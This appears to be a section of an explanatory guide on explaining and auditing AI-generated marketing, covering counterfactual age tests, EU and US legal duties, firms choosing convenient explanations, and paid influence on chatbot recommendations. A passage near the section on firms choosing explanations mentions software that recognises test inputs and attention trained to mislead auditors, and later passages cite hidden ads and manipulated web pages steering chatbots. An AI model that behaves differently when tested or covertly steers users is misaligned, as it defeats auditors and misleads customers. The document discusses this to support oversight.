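1. Copy the brief exactly as the model received it, and change only the age, for example to 20, 50 and 70.
2. Before generating anything, write down what to count, such as how often a line mentions running, offers a discount or contains "Hurry".
3. Generate 1,000 lines from each version, with the model version and settings that produced Ana's email.
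4. Compare the results, allowing for chance and for the number of comparisons.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 lines mention running when the age is 34, and 310 do when it is 70. The difference is 9 percentage points, with this margin of error at the usual 95% level:

$$0.09\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{1000}+\frac{0.31\times0.69}{1000}}\approx0.09\pm0.04$$

The true difference is therefore probably between 5 and 13 points. The firm should tell Ana that her age made a line about running more likely, but it can't tell her whether her own line would have been different, since the model might have mentioned running anyway.

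If 395 of the lines for age 70 had mentioned running, the firm couldn't conclude that age has no effect. Given the margin of error, it could only rule out a drop of more than about five points. The test also doesn't show whether a difference is acceptable. Few people would object to fewer mentions of running, but a smaller discount for older customers would be more serious.

The brief may contain other clues to Ana's age, such as the year she opened her account. If the model relies on that year, changing "34" to "70" will make little difference. In a second test, the firm can replace all the related details with those of a realistic 70-year-old customer. But the purchases would then change too, so the firm couldn't attribute the whole difference to age.

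The retailer should run the same test on the model that selected Ana, because her age may have affected that choice even if it didn't affect the wording. That model gives the same prediction every time it gets the same input, so one run per age is enough.

To test for a general pattern, an auditor could pick 300 customers' briefs at random and generate 40 lines from each, 20 with the real age and 20 with a changed age. Lines from the same brief resemble each other, so she should calculate the margin of error from the differences between customers and not treat all 12,000 lines as independent.

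### Duties to explain

European and American law impose duties to explain automated decisions, disclose facts about advertising and AI, and prove claims. The duty to prove claims is the main one that applies to an ordinary marketing email.

In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, which assesses creditworthiness, had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the result the phone company had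 used.

The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. The firm has to explain the calculation even if it is complex. The CJEU added that the national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

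The changed-age test gives this kind of information more directly than a statement like "Your age contributed 5 points". The judgment concerned a credit score and didn't consider importance scores or generated text, so it's unclear how a court would treat an importance chart.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the calculation was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that when a firm considers information protected, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, which matters for checking explanations because an expert in the case had wanted to compare the customer's score with others calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after.

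Ana probably can't use this right for an ordinary email. It is certain to apply only to decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which a machine makes alone and which have legal or similarly significant effects. The court didn't decide whether advertising can qualify. The official guidelines it cited say targeted advertising typically doesn't, giving the example of a fashion retailer that advertises to women aged 25 to 35 in Brussels. Advertising that exploits a person's vulnerabilities might qualify.

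Ana has other rights under the GDPR that don't depend on Article 22. She can ask for the personal data the retailer holds about her, including any profile it has generated. She can also object to direct marketing, and the retailer must then stop sending it.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers advertisements on online platforms, so it would apply to the retailer's banner on Instagram but not to the retailer's own emails. Article 26, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to give each viewer meaningful information about the "main parameters" that determined who saw the advertisement, and about how to change them where possible. According to *Recital 68* of the Act, this should include the logic used, such as whether the platform matched the advertisement to the page or to a profile of the viewer. Article 26 doesn't require the platform to explain the advertisement's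 wording.

Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026), in *A Year Under the DSA*, examined how well platforms comply. They collected 48,511 "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices from users in Germany, mostly from Facebook, and compared samples of 3,500 each from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. The notices on Facebook and Instagram were fairly detailed. Those on YouTube were mostly generic, and controlled experiments showed that they omitted some targeting criteria. Some notices on X stated only that the reason was not available.

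Large platforms must also publish a searchable record of their advertisements. Google's record omitted 46.5% of the targeting attributes that users had seen in the notices, and X's omitted 28.9%. The records also attributed all targeting to the advertiser, even when experiments showed that the platform's software had added some criteria. A retailer could therefore be blamed for criteria it didn't choose, unless it has kept a record of its own settings.

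Article 26(3) of the DSA goes further than requiring an explanation. It bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, as the DSA Observatory's *What does the DSA mean for online advertising and adtech?* describes. The GDPR's list of such data includes health, religion and political opinions, but not age.

In July 2025, civil society groups asked the European Commission and national authorities to investigate X for a possible breach of this ban. According to the CDT's *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025), the research group AI Forensics had found that X allowed a media company to target users who had engaged with keywords about far-right parties and politicians. AI Forensics uncovered the targeting with a tool that lets people check the advertisements X showed them. The targeting itself was the evidence, and no importance score was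 needed to see that the keywords concerned political views.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation, for decisions that significantly affect a person and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including ones used for credit assessment, employment and education. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed many duties on these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The high-risk list includes targeted job advertisements but not ordinary product marketing, so the retailer would have no duty under Article 86 in Ana's case.

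American law also focuses on decisions with large consequences. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the American law firm Debevoise, cites the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles people to the specific reasons a lender refused them credit. Debevoise calls this rationale explainability, which means identifying the main factors, and notes that the law doesn't require an explanation of how the model weighed every factor.

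### Duties to disclose

Disclosure rules require a firm to state a fact, such as who paid for an advertisement or that a machine made a picture, but not to explain how the result came about. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act includes disclosure rules that require platforms to label advertisements and name the party behind each one and whoever paid for it.

Most of Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers AI-generated content, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Providers of generative systems must mark the output in a form that software can detect, but they have until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems already on the market before August.

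The retailer only uses such a system, so it has fewer duties. It must disclose deepfakes, which could include a realistic picture of an existing shoe if customers would take it for a real photograph. AI-generated text needs a label only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Ana's subject line would normally need no label.

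The rules change if the retailer lets an AI agent correspond with Ana. Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?* says the agent's provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI and on whose behalf it acts. The European Commission's guidelines apply this duty to agents that send emails for a business, but only in direct, two-way exchanges. If an advertising agency alone decides whether and how to use AI, the guidelines require the agency, rather than its client, to label the content.

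A retailer could meet all these duties without knowing which words of the brief influenced the output. Ana can learn from a label that a machine made the picture, which may make her more careful, but she can't use it to contest a decision.

### Duties to prove a claim

If the email says that the shoes "reduce knee strain by 30%", ContextCite might trace the claim to a sentence in the product description, but that sentence may be wrong.

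In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they publish them. How much evidence they need depends on the type of claim, the harm it could do if false, and the cost of testing it. An advertiser who says "tests prove" something needs at least those tests. The commission expects reliable scientific evidence for health claims, so the retailer would probably need a proper study to support the claim about knee strain.

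Even "20% off" is a factual claim. Under the commission's guides on pricing, the former price must be genuine, meaning the seller openly offered the product at that price for a reasonable time. The retailer needs its price history to show this. A chart that traces "20%" to the brief shows only that the model copied the figure correctly.

In the EU, courts and authorities can likewise require a trader to provide evidence for factual claims. None of these rules exempts copy written by a model, so a trader can't defend a claim by saying that a model wrote it. The rules apply to marketing emails as much as to television campaigns, which makes them the most relevant legal duties for most of what a retailer generates.

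### When the firm chooses the explanation

A firm that has to explain its decisions has an interest in which explanation it gives. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from cooperative situations such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant can't contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can usually find one without falsifying anything, because it controls four choices that affect the explanation.

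The first choice is which explanation method to use. In a comparison of four methods on the same model's prediction of one person's income, SHAP gave a high score to the first of 12 features, while DiCE ranked the ninth feature highest. The second choice is the method's settings, such as how quickly LIME's weights fall with distance.

The bank also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a more complex one made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP scores could differ clearly even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. A bank with two equally accurate models could deploy the one whose explanations look better.

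The last choice is the reference data, which serve as the baseline. In a small artificial example by Bordt and colleagues, comparing a person with her own group instead of the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. The retailer could change the importance of Ana's age in the same way. Suppose its model gives "run" a target score of 1 for customers under 40 and 0 for everyone else, and half of all customers are under 40. If the retailer compares Ana with all customers, her age gets an importance score of $1-0.5=0.5$. If it compares her with customers in their thirties, her age gets $1-1=0$. Both calculations are correct, and the retailer could show Ana only the second.

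Explanations based on changed inputs also leave room for choice. Using a standard credit risk dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found that for each person, more than 100 different changes would have reversed the decision. This is a problem for the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested. The retailer could truthfully tell Ana that she would have got a different email if she had bought a kettle, and never mention her age. Ana or an authority should therefore choose which detail to change.

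An authority could take these choices away from the firm by prescribing the method, baseline and list of features before anyone complains, and requiring the firm to use them for every customer. An auditor with access to the model could then repeat the calculation. Such a rule would prevent the trick with Ana's age, though the firm would still choose its model. It would also be easier to enforce than a general duty to be honest.

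Bordt and colleagues doubt that giving auditors access to the model makes the explanations useful. An auditor who can send inputs to the model can test its decisions directly, for example by comparing results for men and women, and can ignore the firm's explanations. If she also gets the source code and training data, she can check whether the firm ran the explanation method properly, but there is still no single correct explanation to compare the result with.

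Bordt and colleagues are right that the auditor shouldn't rely on the firm's chart, but she can still use importance scores by calculating her own to decide what to test first. They accept that an auditor's tests may resemble explanation methods, and mainly want her, rather than the firm, to design them.

Their experiments used models that make predictions from tables of personal data. A text generator would probably give the firm even more freedom, because the firm could also choose the target score and whether the generated prefix receives credit. A supplier could also train attention to mislead, or build software that recognises test inputs. The auditor therefore needs to verify that she is testing the model that wrote to customers, for instance by checking whether it assigns a plausible probability to the emails in the retailer's records.

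### How people misread the scores

Even an accurate chart can mislead people who don't know how to read it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197 about two explanation tools, including SHAP. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Data scientists build models for a living, so a marketing manager or a customer would probably do no better.

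*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI system's advice, in tasks that included judging whether reviews were positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the combined performance of person and AI. If auditors respond the same way, a chart accompanying a firm's answer could make them less critical of the answer.

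Neither study tested explanations of generated marketing text, but they suggest that the retailer should give Ana a result she can understand without training. "When we changed your age to 70, the share of lines mentioning running fell from 40% to 31%" is harder to misread than a bar labelled 0.05, whose meaning depends on the baseline.

### Whether payment shaped a recommendation

Someone who asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy may want to know whether a company paid for the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviews what the large providers had published by May 2026. ChatGPT showed some users labelled ads below its answers, and OpenAI stated that the ads didn't influence the answers. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of advertising. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented service that auctions space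 inside the generated text, although researchers have proposed several ways to do it.

Advertising inside an answer would be hard to notice. In one experiment that Qiu and Mei cite, 49% of users failed to detect advertisements inserted into a chatbot's replies. In another, persuasion by a language model nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored products.

They propose to define commercial influence as the difference that an intervention makes to recommendations. With $x$ for the product, $u$ for the user's preferences, $c$ for the context and $\pi$ for the intervention, such as a paid boost:

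$$\text{influence}=P(x\mid do(\pi),u,c)-P(x\mid do(\varnothing),u,c)$$

The $do$ means someone sets the condition on purpose, as in an experiment, and $\varnothing$ stands for no intervention. If the chatbot recommends the retailer's shoes in 34% of answers with the boost and 18% without it, the influence is 16 percentage points.

Qiu and Mei don't discuss importance scores, but their analysis of chatbots that search for documents shows why such scores can miss the influence. Payment may affect which documents the chatbot finds. With $D$ for the documents, $q$ for the user's question and $s$ for a ranking that takes payment into account, the probability of a recommendation is:

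$$P(x\mid u,q,s)=\sum_D P(x\mid u,D,q)\,P(D\mid q,s)$$

Suppose the search finds the retailer's page for 20% of questions without payment and for 60% with it. The chatbot recommends the shoes in half of its answers when it has read the page, and in a tenth when it hasn't:

| | Search finds the page | Recommendation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without payment | 20% | $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.1=0.18$ |
| With payment | 60% | $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.1=0.34$ |

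The payment affected only which pages the search returned. Once the retailer's page is in the input, it raises the chance of a recommendation from 10% to 50%, so its leave-one-out score is 40 percentage points whether or not the retailer paid. A competitor's page that the paid page pushed out of the results gets no score, because it was never in the model's input.

Importance scores are more useful if the payment buys an instruction in the prompt, such as "prefer our partners' products", and the analyst can see the entire prompt. If the provider trained the model to prefer a brand, the cause is not in the input. In both cases, the reliable test is to compare many answers with and without the intervention. The chatbot's operator can do this, but outside auditors usually can't see how the search ranks documents, let alone remove the intervention.

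The definition also requires someone to decide what the chatbot would recommend without the intervention. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that a neutral baseline is hard to define, because models have built-in biases and their answers vary with the wording of the question. A company can also influence a chatbot by rewriting its own web pages, without paying the chatbot's operator. In one study they cite, manipulated web pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera.

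Influence is harder to measure when it is less visible. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of influence. A chatbot can name a product, or it can present a whole category favourably, for instance by advising someone to buy a treadmill when a large treadmill maker has paid for that advice. It can also steer people towards an action, such as using a particular booking service, or gradually change their preferences over many conversations. Removing the payment for one question would reveal the first level fairly easily but miss a preference that formed over months. Qiu and Mei say most of the evidence on the last three levels shows what is feasible, not what companies already do.

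Current disclosure rules give users only a partial explanation of a recommendation. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, in Prighter's copy, requires platforms that recommend content to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use and the reasons for those criteria's relative importance. This general description doesn't tell a user whether payment changed the recommendation she just received. The duty applies to a chatbot only if the law treats it as such a platform.

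### What to keep on record

Unless the retailer has kept what it needs, it can't run the changed-age test or prove a claim later. Debevoise uses "process explainability" to mean an account of the steps by which people and AI produced something. For the cover picture of its article, the firm could describe who worked with ChatGPT and when, what the first prompt was, what the later versions were and who approved the result, but it couldn't explain why the model used a particular font.

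A retailer can keep a similar account of every campaign without access to the model's parameters:

- **Selection:** the model version, the customer data it used, its prediction for each customer, the cut-off, and any targeting settings on outside platforms.
- **Generation:** the exact brief with all attachments, the model version and settings, and the lines it produced.
- **Human decisions:** why the firm ran the campaign, who chose or edited the final line, and who approved it.
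- **Claims:** the evidence for each factual statement, with the date on which the firm had it. For a discount, this includes the price history.
- **Payments:** any agreement that could affect how a platform, search engine or chatbot presents the product.
- **Tests:** what the firm planned to measure, what it changed and all the results, including those it didn't like. If it used importance scores, it should also record the method, target score and baseline.

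This list is practical and not a legal minimum. The GDPR also limits how long a firm may keep personal data, so the retailer can't store every customer's brief indefinitely. It could keep the briefs for as long as complaints are likely, and afterwards keep only the test results and the template without names.

The model is the easiest item to lose. A retailer that rents its model can record which version it used, but can't rerun that version after the supplier withdraws it. If Ana complains a year later, when only a newer model is available, results from that model would be weak evidence about her email. The retailer should therefore test the effect of age before the campaign starts and keep the generated lines.
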